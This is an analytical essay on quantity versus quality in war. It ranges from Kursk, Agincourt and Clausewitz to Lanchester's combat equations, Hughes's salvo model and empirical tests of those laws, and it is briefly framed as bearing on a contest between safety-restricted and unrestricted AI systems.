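# Quantity versus quality in military history and industrial mobilization, and what the record suggests for AI

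## What quantity, quality and industrial depth mean in war

Whether quantity or quality matters more in war is one of the oldest questions in military thought. Sometimes a force wins because it has more soldiers, weapons or factories than its opponent, and sometimes a smaller force wins because its weapons, troops or methods are better. Governments face this tradeoff when they set defense budgets, since one excellent aircraft usually costs as much as several adequate ones. Commanders must also weigh numbers against quality when deciding whether to fight a larger army. Many historical examples support each side, partly because people who argue about the question often mean different things by "quantity" and "quality".

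The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Suppose one group has more compute, the computing capacity to train and run AI models, than its opponent. It can run more copies of its systems, but it restricts them to keep them safe. The restrictions may make each copy less capable or slower, and that loss is the safety handicap. The opponent might run fewer copies with no restrictions. Whether the larger, restricted group would prevail is a question of numbers against individual effectiveness, and there is far more evidence on that from war than from AI. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on why numbers mattered in war.

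### The basic terms

Quantity, or mass, is the number of fighting units or weapons that one side can bring to bear. Quality is how much one of those units achieves against an opposing unit. The battle of Kursk illustrates both. In the summer of 1943, Germany tried to cut off a large bulge in the Soviet line there. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Germany had about 2,700 tanks and assault guns, against 3,600 Soviet tanks in the bulge and 5,000 across the front. The German tanks were better, at least on paper. The new Panther's gun outranged the Soviet T-34's, and Soviet fire could not penetrate the Tiger's armor at long range. But more than 150 of the first 200 Panthers were out of action within 48 hours, mostly because they broke down and the Germans lacked the supplies to repair them. Quality therefore has to include reliability and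 repair, since a tank achieves nothing if it never reaches the fight.

Whether quantity or quality won a battle can depend on what is counted. At Agincourt in 1415, an English army under Henry V broke a French attack with longbows. A Hoover Institution article presents this as a victory of cheap mass over expensive quality, with archers shooting ten arrows a minute at mounted knights, the costliest fighting men in Europe. By the article's own figures, though, the English had 5,000 to 6,000 archers against 8,000 to 10,000 French men-at-arms. Mud and narrow ground also slowed the attackers. Agincourt was a victory for quantity if one counts arrows, which the English shot at about 50,000 a minute, but for quality if one counts men.

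The exchange ratio is one side's losses divided by the other's. By the same article's count, the Germans lost 1,612 armored vehicles at Kursk and the Soviets lost over 6,000, or about 3.7 for every German one. (The article's text gives "five times", which does not match its numbers.) The Germans lost the battle even though this ratio was strongly in their favor.

They could lose it because the Soviet Union was able to absorb the losses. Attrition means wearing down an opponent by inflicting losses faster than the opponent can replace or bear them. *Butcher's Bills* (Hickman 2023), a study of the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, contrasts attrition with maneuver, in which a commander seeks a decisive battle. Attrition can also happen without combat. A French army that came to besiege Lisbon met a chain of 59 redoubts and forts covering 22 miles, and left once it could no longer live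 off the surrounding country.

Industrial depth is the capacity to produce, replace and expand forces over a long conflict, and it determines how bad an exchange ratio a side can sustain. If side A loses E tanks for every tank side B loses, and B builds just enough to replace its losses, A must build at least E tanks for each of B's to replace its own. At Kursk's rate of loss, E is 3.7. The Hoover Institution's production figures for 1943, 24,000 T-34s against 1,800 Panthers, give a ratio of 13 to 1, far above 3.7, but the real margin was much narrower. Germany also built other tanks and assault guns that year, and the Soviet figure looks more like the output of all types than of T-34s alone.

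Armies also need people, and mobilization turns a peacetime economy and population into armed forces and weapons production. Revolutionary France was an early large-scale example. In 1793 its government, which distrusted the old royal army and was at war with much of Europe, called up 300,000 men in February and followed in August with the *levée en masse*, a general conscription. Hickman writes that the intention was to overwhelm the republic's enemies with larger numbers. France had about thirty million people, against a little over twenty million in all the German states. Even so, France ran short of young men, and its army came to depend on foreigners. Between 1797 and 1814 it took 164,000 conscripts and more than 44,000 volunteers from the Italian republics and the Kingdom of Italy.

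### Engagement, campaign and war

The question of whether numbers beat quality can apply to a single engagement, a campaign (a connected series of engagements with one aim) or a whole war, and the quantity that matters differs at each level. In an engagement, it is the troops on the field that day. In a campaign, it is the force a commander can move, feed and concentrate. In a war, it is what the population and the economy can keep supplying.

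Napoleon's last campaigns show that a commander can win battles and still lose the war. Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against him, gives the figures in *On War*. At Dresden in August 1813, Napoleon had 120,000 men against 220,000 and won. At Leipzig two months later, he had 160,000 against 280,000 and lost both the battle and Germany. Early in 1814 he beat parts of the invading armies at Montmirail and Montereau, but he abdicated in April. Hickman sees a similar pattern across Napoleon's whole career, in which he won short wars of maneuver when he was young but his later, grander wars turned into attrition. In the hundreds of engagements Hickman analyzes, larger numbers went with victory but also with higher casualties, which matter more the longer a war lasts.

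Frederick the Great of Prussia, by contrast, lost to the Austrians at Kolin in June 1757 but won at Rossbach and Leuthen later that year, and he survived the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, with his kingdom intact.

Weapons can also succeed at one level and fail at another. In 1944 and 1945 Germany fired more than 9,500 V-1 flying bombs at Britain. The defenders learned to stop 90% of them, but they could not stop the V-2, a supersonic rocket. Individually, the V-2 was the better weapon, but according to the Hoover Institution each one cost a hundred times as much as a V-1 and carried a smaller warhead. The V-2 program used as much labor and precision machining as several armored divisions would have needed, and neither weapon affected the outcome of the war.

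### Clausewitz on superior numbers

The classic case for numbers is in a short chapter of *On War*, the eighth of Book 3. Clausewitz sets aside everything particular to a battle (its purpose, its circumstances, the courage of the troops), so that only the number of combatants is left to decide the result. Because he had to remove so much to get there, he concludes that number is only one factor among many in a real battle, and that a small advantage in it may be worth very little. But the advantage can be twofold, threefold or fourfold, and at some point it must outweigh all the other factors, which makes numbers the most important one.

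To judge how large that is, he looks at the Europe of his day, where armies had become much alike in equipment, organization and practical skill. They still differed in the spirit of their troops and the talent of their generals. When two armies are nearly equal in quality, little can offset a difference in numbers, so he expects the smaller one to win only rarely. He finds no modern European equivalent of Marathon, where the Greeks beat a larger Persian army in 490 BC. His evidence is a handful of battles in which Frederick or Napoleon, the best generals he knew of, fought a larger army.

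| Battle | Commander's force | Enemy force | Enemy's advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuthen, 1757 (Frederick) | 30,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 to 1 | Won |
| Rossbach, 1757 (Frederick) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 to 1 | Won |
| Dresden, 1813 (Napoleon) | 120,000 | 220,000 | 1.8 to 1 | Won |
| Leipzig, 1813 (Napoleon) | 160,000 | 280,000 | 1.75 to 1 | Lost |
| Kolin, 1757 (Frederick) | 30,000 | 50,000 | 1.7 to 1 | Lost |

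He maintains that Leuthen and Rossbach are the only victories over an enemy with at least double the numbers. He treats them as exceptions because it took a commander like Frederick to win them, and even Frederick failed at Kolin, where he was outnumbered by less. If double numbers weigh so heavily against the greatest commanders, he argues, then in ordinary cases a considerable superiority, even one short of two to one, will be enough to win however unfavorable the other circumstances.

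I doubt the evidence can carry quite that much.

The list is short, and its results do not follow the odds, since the two defeats came at the smallest numerical disadvantages. Clausewitz also leaves out the battles that outnumbered generals avoided. Generals usually decline to fight an army twice the size of their own, so victories at those odds would be rare even if the odds mattered less than he thought. He also sets aside Narva, where Charles XII of Sweden beat a much larger Russian army in 1700, partly because too little was known about the battle and partly because he considered the Russians of that time hardly European. The second reason is at least consistent with his argument, which covers only armies of similar quality.

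Clausewitz's practical advice, that a state should enter the field with as large an army as it can, holds up better against these objections than his threshold does. He insists that this advice was not a commonplace. Most histories of eighteenth-century wars mentioned the size of the armies only in passing or left it out, and some critics believed in an ideal size beyond which extra troops were a burden. Revolutionary propaganda also obscured the French advantage in numbers at Valmy in 1792 by presenting the battle as a triumph of patriotic spirit. Hickman gives the French 52,000 men against 34,000 Prussians and attributes the victory mainly to French artillery.

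The government usually fixes the total size of the army, so a general with the smaller army has to bring more troops than the enemy to the point that decides the battle. Clausewitz thinks this depends mainly on reading the opposing commander correctly, daring to leave only a small force in front of him for a while, and being willing to give up what is unimportant. Calculating distances and marching times matters less. An army can thus be outnumbered in the campaign and still have the larger force in the engagement, so Clausewitz rejects the idea that superior numbers are a necessary condition of victory.

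### "Quantity has a quality all its own"

Sayings about numbers in war tend to become attached to famous names. Hickman notes that people credit Voltaire or Napoleon with the remark that God is on the side of the biggest battalions, although the marquise de Sévigné had written much the same of fortune decades before Voltaire, in a letter about a battle of 1673. A popular modern saying, "quantity has a quality all its own", is usually attributed to Stalin and sometimes to Lenin. The British ambassador Karen Pierce quoted it as Lenin's at the UN Security Council in April 2018, and the Russian ambassador answered with the title of an article Lenin did write, *Better Fewer, But Better*. *Socialist Standard*, which reported the exchange in its *Cooking the Books* column, knew of no evidence that Lenin had said the line Pierce quoted.

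Mullins (2021), in *quantity/quality*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the earliest known use of the line to Ruth Davis, a Pentagon research official quoted in *Science* on June 9, 1978. It spread quickly from 1980, often attributed to Lenin. Goranson (2021), replying on the list, thought Lenin an unlikely source because so much of his work exists in translation. Wikiquote's page *Joseph Stalin* reports no evidence that the wording is Stalin's and dates it to the US defense industry in 1979, a year later than Mullins's find. The page also notes that Stalin may have said it before the Second World War, but it only links to his Russian books and gives no quotation. Unless someone finds such a passage, the best guess is that Americans coined the line during the Cold War. They were arguing about the subject then. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tactical Fighter Development*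 (1981) described a controversy over "quality vs. quantity" in fighter aircraft, in which General William Momyer, a former head of Tactical Air Command, still held that "if we must choose, our choice is quality."

A similar-sounding Marxist idea probably encouraged the attribution. In *Dialectical and Historical Materialism*, Stalin (1938) wrote that small quantitative changes build up until they produce a sudden change in quality, as when heated water turns to steam. He used this to argue for revolution over reform, not to claim that a large army beats a good one.

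In *Anti-Dühring*, published in 1877, Engels applied to combat the idea that quantity can turn into quality. He cited Napoleon's comparison of French cavalrymen, who rode badly but were disciplined, with the Mamelukes of Egypt, who were superb horsemen but lacked discipline. According to Napoleon, two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, 100 of each were equal, 300 Frenchmen generally beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes. Engels explained that discipline works through close formation and planned movement, which require a minimum number of riders to be effective. This is a stronger claim than the popular saying, which means only that enough numbers can substitute for quality, because in Napoleon's example each French rider becomes more valuable as the group grows.

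### Technology and skill

The Mamelukes also show that quality has more than one source. They had better mounts and better individual riders, but lost to an army that fought better together. A unit may outperform its opponent because of its technology (what its equipment can do) or its skill (how well its people use what they have). Skill here includes training, discipline and leadership. Wellington put a number on one man's skill when he reckoned Napoleon's presence on a battlefield to be worth another 40,000 troops.

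Good troops and good weapons are hard to tell apart as causes of victory when an army has both. If well-trained troops win with modern weapons, we don't learn how they would have done with old ones. The separation is easier in the wars of 1792 to 1815, because all the armies carried smooth-bore muskets and cannon, so technology explains little of the difference between them. The Dupuy Institute, which studies combat through historical data, calculates a "relative combat effectiveness value" for two opposing forces, which treats the fighting quality of the troops as separate from their numbers. It rates Northern and Southern soldiers in the American Civil War as virtually equal. When soldiers are that evenly matched, numbers, weapons and generalship have to explain the result.

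## How numbers compound in combat models

Clausewitz held that a large enough advantage in numbers must outweigh everything else, but he could only estimate from a handful of battles how large it has to be. Simple equations give an exact answer for an idealized fight. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked them out at the start of the First World War, with combat between aircraft in mind. Naval officers had done so earlier, and *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) dates the first version to 1902. Real battles fit these equations unevenly, so they are mainly useful for showing when numbers count for more.

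### The square law

Let A and B be the numbers of units that two forces have left. Every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, and it switches to a new target as soon as the old one is out of action. In each unit of time, one A unit destroys a units of B, and one B unit destroys b units of A. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

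It is possible to find the winner without solving for time. The quantity aA² changes at the rate 2aA × dA/dt, which is −2abAB. The quantity bB² changes at the rate 2bB × dB/dt, which is also −2abAB. Since both fall equally fast, the difference between them,

aA² − bB²,

stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, A can never be the side that reaches zero, so A wins. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls aA² and bB² the fighting strengths of the two forces. Twice the effectiveness per unit gives twice the strength, but twice the numbers give four times the strength. This is the square law.

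The square arises because an extra unit helps in two ways. It adds its own fire, and it gives the enemy one more target, which reduces the fire on each of the others. Lanchester gave the example of a machine gun that does the work of sixteen rifles. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, because 16 × 250² = 1,000². Dividing 1,000 by sixteen would give only about 63. Each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would otherwise have spread over four riflemen, so he lasts a quarter as long, and over that shorter life he does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

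The larger side also loses fewer units than one might expect. If 1,000 units fight 500 of the same quality until the smaller side is destroyed, the larger side has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, left. It loses about 134 units while destroying 500.

### The linear law

Lanchester thought this advantage was a modern one. When men fought with swords and spears, each usually faced one opponent, and the extra men in the larger army stood behind the line waiting their turn. Suppose a front has room for w pairs of fighters. A then loses bw men per unit of time and B loses aw, however many are waiting. A's losses are always b/a times B's, so the constant quantity is now

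aA − bB.

Under Lanchester's linear law, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. The law applies with any weapon if a narrow front limits how many on each side can fight at once.

The linear law also covers unaimed fire, as when gunners shell a wood that they know the enemy is in but cannot see anyone. A shell is more likely to hit something if more enemies are in the wood. A's losses therefore depend on its own numbers as well as B's:

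dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other gives the same b/a as before. The larger force fires more shells, but it is also easier to hit, and the two effects cancel. MacKay adds that unaimed fire does less damage the more widely the target force spreads out. A tank force can exploit this by shooting from dispersed, hidden positions, so that it can aim while the enemy has to fire without aiming. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) follows the usual classification, applying the linear law to ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire and the square law to direct fire.

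Commanders can sometimes choose which of Lanchester's laws applies by choosing the range at which they fight. Lanchester imagined 100 men with machine guns, each worth sixteen rifles, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range both sides can only fire at an area, so the linear law applies and the gunners win with a strength of 1,600 against 1,200. At short range both sides can aim at individual men, so the square law applies, and the gunners have a strength of 16 × 100² = 160,000 against 1,200² = 1,440,000. The riflemen should therefore close the distance, even at the risk of very heavy losses. If they lost half their men on the way, the remaining 600 would still have a strength of 360,000, more than twice that of the gunners.

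### 300 aircraft against 950

A larger example shows how sharply the result can turn on the conditions. One air force has 300 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as the enemy's. The other has 950. Under the square law the strengths are:

9 × 300² = 810,000

950² = 902,500

The 950 win. The difference in strength is 92,500, and its square root is about 304, so they have about 304 aircraft left after losing about 646 to destroy 300. Under the linear law they would lose, with a strength of 950 against 2,700, and about 194 of the 300 better aircraft would survive.

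Even under the square law, the margin is thin. The 300 would win if each were a little over ten times as lethal instead of nine. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength is its total number of units squared, multiplied by their average effectiveness, provided the enemy shoots at all of them alike. By that formula, the 300 would also win if joined by just 31 ordinary aircraft, or by 35 unarmed decoys that the enemy could not tell from real aircraft. The decoys would help by absorbing fire that would otherwise hit the better aircraft.

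Under the same formula, if each tank is scored as 30 soldiers, a force of 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks has a strength of 1,600 × 1,020, or 1,632,000. The tanks add the firepower of 600 soldiers but give the enemy only 20 more targets. Some planners make the common error of squaring 1,600, which gives 2,560,000.

### Meeting the larger force in parts

The 950 win only if they all fight at once. Suppose the 300 catch them in two groups of 475. The first group has a strength of 475² = 225,625, which leaves the better side with 810,000 − 225,625 = 584,375, or about 255 aircraft. The second group takes away another 225,625, so the better side ends with 358,750, or about 200 aircraft, and has destroyed all 950. In general, as MacKay shows, a force that fights in N equal groups, one after another, has only 1/N of its original strength.

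| Groups the 950 fight in | Their total strength | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 902,500 | 304 of the 950 |
| 2 | 451,250 | 200 of the 300 |
| 4 | 225,625 | 255 of the 300 |
| 10 | 90,250 | 283 of the 300 |

The larger force can lose even when the split is very uneven. If only 52 of the 950 arrive late and fight separately, the 300 win with about ten aircraft left. Clausewitz's advice to outnumber the enemy at the decisive point, even when outnumbered overall, exploits this effect. Under the linear law, dividing the larger force would not weaken it, since each unit contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present.

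A large force can also fail to use its numbers while staying together. MacKay considers a small, very effective force in a "target-rich environment", where it has enemies all around it but the enemies get in one another's way. Only about as many of them can shoot as there are targets to shoot at. With B₀ for the larger force's starting number, the equations become:

dA/dt = −bA

dB/dt = −aAB/B₀

The smaller force now loses units in proportion to its own numbers, so extra enemies do not make it shrink any faster. In the example, by the time the 300 have fallen to 150, the 950 have fallen to about 230, and from there the better side wins under either law. MacKay concludes that the early part of such a fight may follow the linear law even though everyone is aiming. The outcome for the 950 therefore depends on whether most of them can find a target and fire at the same time, and it is not clear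 that they could with nearly a thousand aircraft in the air.

### The Me 262 estimate

The factor of nine comes from the last weeks of the Second World War in Europe. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues 2026), a paper from the American research organization RAND, uses air combat on March 18 and April 10, 1945, as a historical case of a very large gap in quality between two capable air forces. It compares the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with American propeller-driven fighters. Over those two days, the Americans flew 1,415 fighter sorties (flights by individual aircraft) and the Me 262s flew 92. The paper estimates that the jets were about nine times as lethal. Under the square law, a side needs √9 = 3 times the numbers to cancel that advantage, and the Americans flew more than fifteen times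 as many sorties.

In the square law, lethality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemies, relative to the rate at which one enemy unit does. It differs from the exchange ratio, which is the number of enemies destroyed for each unit lost. The 300 better aircraft lose the fight even though they destroy a little over two aircraft for each one of their own. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an article about the RAND report, confuses the two measures when it describes the better aircraft as killing nine enemies for each one lost. At that exchange ratio, the 300 would destroy 2,700 aircraft before they ran out, and the 950 would have no chance. The difference between lethality and the exchange ratio was even larger in 1945. If the estimate of ninefold lethality compares kills per sortie, then with fifteen American sorties to each German one,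 the Americans lost only about six aircraft for every ten jets.

The estimate depends heavily on how many American fighters one counts. Many of the 1,415 may never have come near a jet. If only half did, the same losses would imply a lethality of about 4.5 to 1, and a force a little over twice as large would be enough to match it. The jets were also attacking bombers. According to Phil Zimmer, more than 1,220 Allied bombers took part in the March 18 raid on Berlin, when Me 262s first used air-to-air rockets in combat. Two days of attacks on escorted bombers are only a rough guide to how a battle between fighters alone would go.

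According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. An earlier RAND simulation of an air war over Taiwan suggests that single types of aircraft might do better. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* reports that the simulation gave the American F-22 an advantage of 27 to 1 over Chinese aircraft, so China would need about five times as many aircraft to cancel it. The average advantage for all American and Taiwanese aircraft was much lower, at 4.7 to 1. China still won many of the simulated wars, because its missiles hit the air bases and left China flying 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. The square of 3.7 is about 13.7, nearly three times the strength needed to offset 4.7. The square law probably overstates China's advantage, though, because those sorties were spread over a whole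 day rather than flown in one fight.

### When a better unit is worth its price

Armed forces have to pay for quality, so the practical question is how much better an expensive unit must be. Suppose two sides have the same budget, M. One spends it on basic units that cost 1 each, and gets M of them. The other buys units that cost c times as much and are e times as effective, and gets M/c of them. Under the square law the basic force has a strength of M², and the expensive force has

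e × (M/c)² = (e/c²) × M².

The expensive force wins only if e is greater than c². A unit at twice the price must be more than four times as effective, and a unit at three times the price more than nine times. Under the linear law, e only has to be greater than c.

If the 300 aircraft cost as much in total as the 950, each costs about 3.2 times as much as one of its opponents. An aircraft nine times as effective as its opponent is then well worth its price under the linear law, which requires it to be more than 3.2 times as effective, but not under the square law, which requires more than ten times. A buyer who does not know whether the next war will consist of open, general engagements or of ambushes and long-range shelling cannot know which aircraft is the better purchase.

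The rule is less harsh on quality than it sounds. A unit's effectiveness is how fast it destroys the enemy multiplied by how hard it is to destroy. A tank that costs three times as much therefore breaks even if it kills three times as fast and withstands three times as much damage, because it is then nine times as effective. The units that fall short are those that improve only one of the two, such as an aircraft with far better missiles that is as easy to shoot down as before. The price must also include everything a unit needs to fight. Cheap aircraft with human pilots still need many pilots, which is why Burdette and colleagues expect robotic aircraft to change the calculation.

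### Salvos and thresholds

Lanchester's equations describe combat as a steady stream of small blows that nobody can intercept. That suits gunfire, but a modern warship fires a few missiles at a time, a single hit may cripple the target, and the target can shoot missiles down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School built a separate model for missile combat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combats Equations* (1991), his student Jeffrey Cares summarized the difference by treating combat power as pulses and subtracting the defender's actions from each pulse.

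Suppose A ships attack B ships. Each attacker fires s accurate missiles in a salvo, each defender can shoot down d of them, and it takes h hits to put a ship out of action. The defenders lose

(sA − dB)/h

ships, though never fewer than zero or more than B. Hughes assumes that the defenses stop every accurate missile until they are saturated, and that every accurate missile after that is a hit.

Missile defense creates a threshold that an attack must exceed to do any damage. Suppose four defending ships can each shoot down ten missiles and survive one hit but not two, and each attacking ship fires eight missiles. Five attackers do no damage, because the defenders can shoot down all 40 missiles. A sixth attacker raises the salvo to 48, and eight missiles get through, enough to put all four defenders out of action. If the six attack in two groups of three, and the defenses recover in between,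 neither group's 24 missiles do any damage. Dividing a force weakens it under the square law, but here it can make the whole attack fail.

Real defenses let some missiles through before they are saturated, so the threshold would be less sharp. The threshold also depends on whether the ships can protect one another. The formula pools their defenses, but Hughes points out that attackers may do better by concentrating on some of the targets. If each ship in the example can shoot down only missiles aimed at itself, five attackers can ignore one ship and send 13 or 14 missiles at each of the other three, hitting each at least three times.

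Salvos also change the value of numbers when both sides' attacks get through. Hughes's example is the four Pacific carrier battles of 1942, which put 13 of the 23 carriers engaged out of action. He found that the results fit a simple rule, that one carrier's aircraft could disable one enemy carrier. Suppose three carriers meet two. With continuous fire and equal quality, the three would win and lose the equivalent of only 0.76 of a carrier. If both sides launch at once, the three still win but lose two carriers, as they would under the linear law, because the two launch their full strike before they are disabled. If the two find the enemy first and only they strike, just one enemy carrier is left to face them, and the force that began larger can no longer win. Hughes therefore puts great weight on scouting. By 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that he had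 to add the defensive term to match the actual results.

He still found numbers to be the most consistently valuable attribute of a fleet. A force with half as many ships as its opponent reaches parity only if each ship has twice the striking power, defensive firepower and staying power (the number of hits it can take), all three together. When he varied those qualities separately, none was reliably worth more than the others. These comparisons no longer hold once one side has more missiles than it needs to disable the whole enemy fleet, since the surplus does no further damage, or once the defenses stop every missile.

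## What battle records show about numbers, technology and skill

The square law and the linear law predict different losses, so records of real battles can test them. Ideally, those records would show each side's troop numbers and losses for every day of the fighting. Records that detailed are scarce, so researchers have repeatedly tested the laws on the same few battles.

### A good fit at Iwo Jima

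In 1954, the analyst J. H. Engel carried out the best-known test of the square law by applying it to Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in February and March 1945. About 73,000 Americans landed within a week, against 21,500 defenders. Engel knew the American losses for each day, but for the Japanese he knew only their starting number and that almost none remained at the end. He used these figures to work out each side's kill rate, plotted the American strength that the square law predicted with those rates, and judged by eye that it agreed with the actual strength.

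Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the exercise by computer. Engel's curve has an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But the linear law also scored 0.903, and the logarithmic law scored 0.941. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might in an epidemic. Stymfal then tried more than 10,000 other versions of the equations, and a wide range of them scored above 0.99.

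High scores were easy to achieve. Every version took the American reinforcements as given, so it reproduced the largest jumps in American strength, including one of 13,000 men in a day. And without daily Japanese figures to check against, almost any course of Japanese losses was acceptable if it began and ended at the right number. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, adds that Engel tested the model on the same data he had used to set its kill rates.

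Estimates of soldier quality depend heavily on which law is used. Each side lost about 21,000 men. Under the linear law, equal losses mean equal effectiveness, and in Stymfal's best linear fit the two sides' soldiers are almost exactly equal. In the square law fit, each Japanese soldier is about five times as effective as an American, because the Japanese inflicted the same losses with far fewer men. The American figures favor the square law, but only daily Japanese figures could settle which law fits better.

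Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle. The island was small, the fighting was continuous, and the defenders fought almost to the last man without going on the offensive. A law that holds there may not hold in battles where armies maneuver, rest and retreat.

### Poorer fits elsewhere

Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the 1950 Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War. No single pair of kill rates fit the whole campaign. The law fit once they divided the campaign into three battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days. But a model in which each side loses a constant number of men per day, regardless of the size of either force, also fit. They concluded that the square law was neither proved nor disproved.

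Better data, with daily figures for both sides, came from Kursk and from the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Western Allies in December 1944. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fit well or consistently did better than the others. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the troops fighting each day, which improved the linear law's fit most. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, give the scores from both studies.

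| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American strength (Stymfal) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ardennes, troops and weapons combined (Lucas and Turkes) | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, troops and weapons combined (Lucas and Turkes) | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only troops in combat (Lucas and Dinges) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The scores for Kursk rose to about 0.8 when Lucas and Dinges split the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defenses and the later withdrawal. But they got the same score by assuming average losses for each phase and ignoring the size of the armies. Once they knew what the armies were doing on a given day, they learned little more about the losses from the armies' size.

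When so many models do about equally well, small changes in method can change which one fits best. Bracken had earlier used data from the first ten days of the Ardennes campaign and favored the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fit.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, December 2025) refitted the Kursk and Iwo Jima records one day at a time, using kill rates estimated from earlier days to predict the next. It scored the predictions on daily losses, which are much harder to match than total strength. At Iwo Jima the square law scored between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many past days went into the estimate. At Kursk it scored below zero for both armies in every trial, which means that predicting the battle's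 average daily loss each day would have been more accurate. The paper's own model scored above zero in every trial, but it predicts an army's strength from that army's earlier numbers alone, so its success is not evidence that the enemy's numbers mattered.

In *Lanchester equations have been weighed…*, Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, counts nine tests between 1977 and 2004 and concludes that none of them established either of Lanchester's laws for ground combat. Seven of the nine use Kursk, the Ardennes or both, so the tests are not fully independent. In the Dupuy Institute's *Bigger Fleets Win* (2023), Lawrence argues that a model that cannot reproduce combat with simpler weapons is unlikely to predict combat with complicated ones, so he thinks failures on old battles count against a model of modern war.

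### Troops present and troops engaged

Lanchester's laws may fail partly because analysts use the wrong numbers. The variables in the equations are the numbers of units that are shooting, while most records give the number of soldiers who were present.

In a study of the American Civil War, Weiss (1966) found that the larger side in small battles suffered relatively fewer losses, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on each side, Johnson reports, an army tended to lose men in proportion to its own size, whatever the size of its opponent. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, counted only the troops effectively engaged in the same war and found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers, so a side with twice as many men in action lost half as many as its enemy.

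Kirkpatrick presents this as a limit on the square law, and it is one when the law is applied to whole armies. But the inverse ratio is exactly what the law predicts for equally good troops who are all in action. The law could therefore hold for the part of an army that fights even if it fails for the whole army, because a general with 80,000 men may never get half of them into the battle. It is hard, though, for an analyst to decide which troops were "effectively" engaged without being influenced by how much they achieved.

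Evidence from Kursk supports the same conclusion. Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet troops facing them. The product correlated closely with Soviet losses, at 0.89, as the linear law would predict. But from the fourth day on, the amount of ammunition fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, even though the data covered only soldiers taking part in the battle.

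Numbers have some bearing on who wins. Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, analyzed a US Army database of 660 battles from 1600 to 1982 and found that attackers won more often the more they outnumbered the defenders, though the ratio was an unreliable guide to any single battle. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, also found the ratio a poor predictor in sixty engagements of the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944. Fain then estimated an exponent that should be 0 under Lanchester's square law and 1 under his linear law. The estimate was −0.59, which would mean that troops become deadlier as their own side shrinks. When Fain replaced troop numbers with scores that also reflected weapons, terrain, defensive positions, morale and leadership, the exponent rose to 0.47, within the expected range. Neither version fit the data closely,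 but the change suggests that troop numbers alone left out something important.

### Dupuy's measure of fighting quality

Those scores came from an organization founded by Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and historian who spent decades trying to put a number on what head counts leave out. His combat effectiveness value compares how an army actually did with how it should have done:

combat effectiveness value = actual combat power ratio / theoretical combat power ratio

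The theoretical ratio reflects numbers, weapons and circumstances such as a defensive position. The actual ratio reflects whether each side accomplished its mission, how much ground it gained or held, and how many casualties it took.

In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), Dupuy works through the example of the battle of Antietam in September 1862. The Union general McClellan had 89,000 men and attacked Lee's 39,000 Confederates. After allowing for Lee's defensive position, Dupuy puts the theoretical ratio at 1.4 to 1 in the Union's favor, or 0.71 from the Confederate side. Lee held the field, and Dupuy scores the actual result at 1.16 to 1 for him. Dividing the actual result by the theoretical ratio gives a Confederate value of 1.16 / 0.71 = 1.63. Since Dupuy regards both sides' soldiers as equally good, he credits the whole difference to the generals, and rates Lee at 10 and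 McClellan at 6.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Lee had fewer than half as many men, so a theoretical ratio of only 1.4 implies that his position multiplied his strength by about 1.6. If Dupuy had valued the position at 2 instead, Lee's advantage would have fallen from 1.63 to about 1.3. The score for the result is also open to dispute, because some historians call Antietam a Union victory and would start from a figure lower than 1.16.

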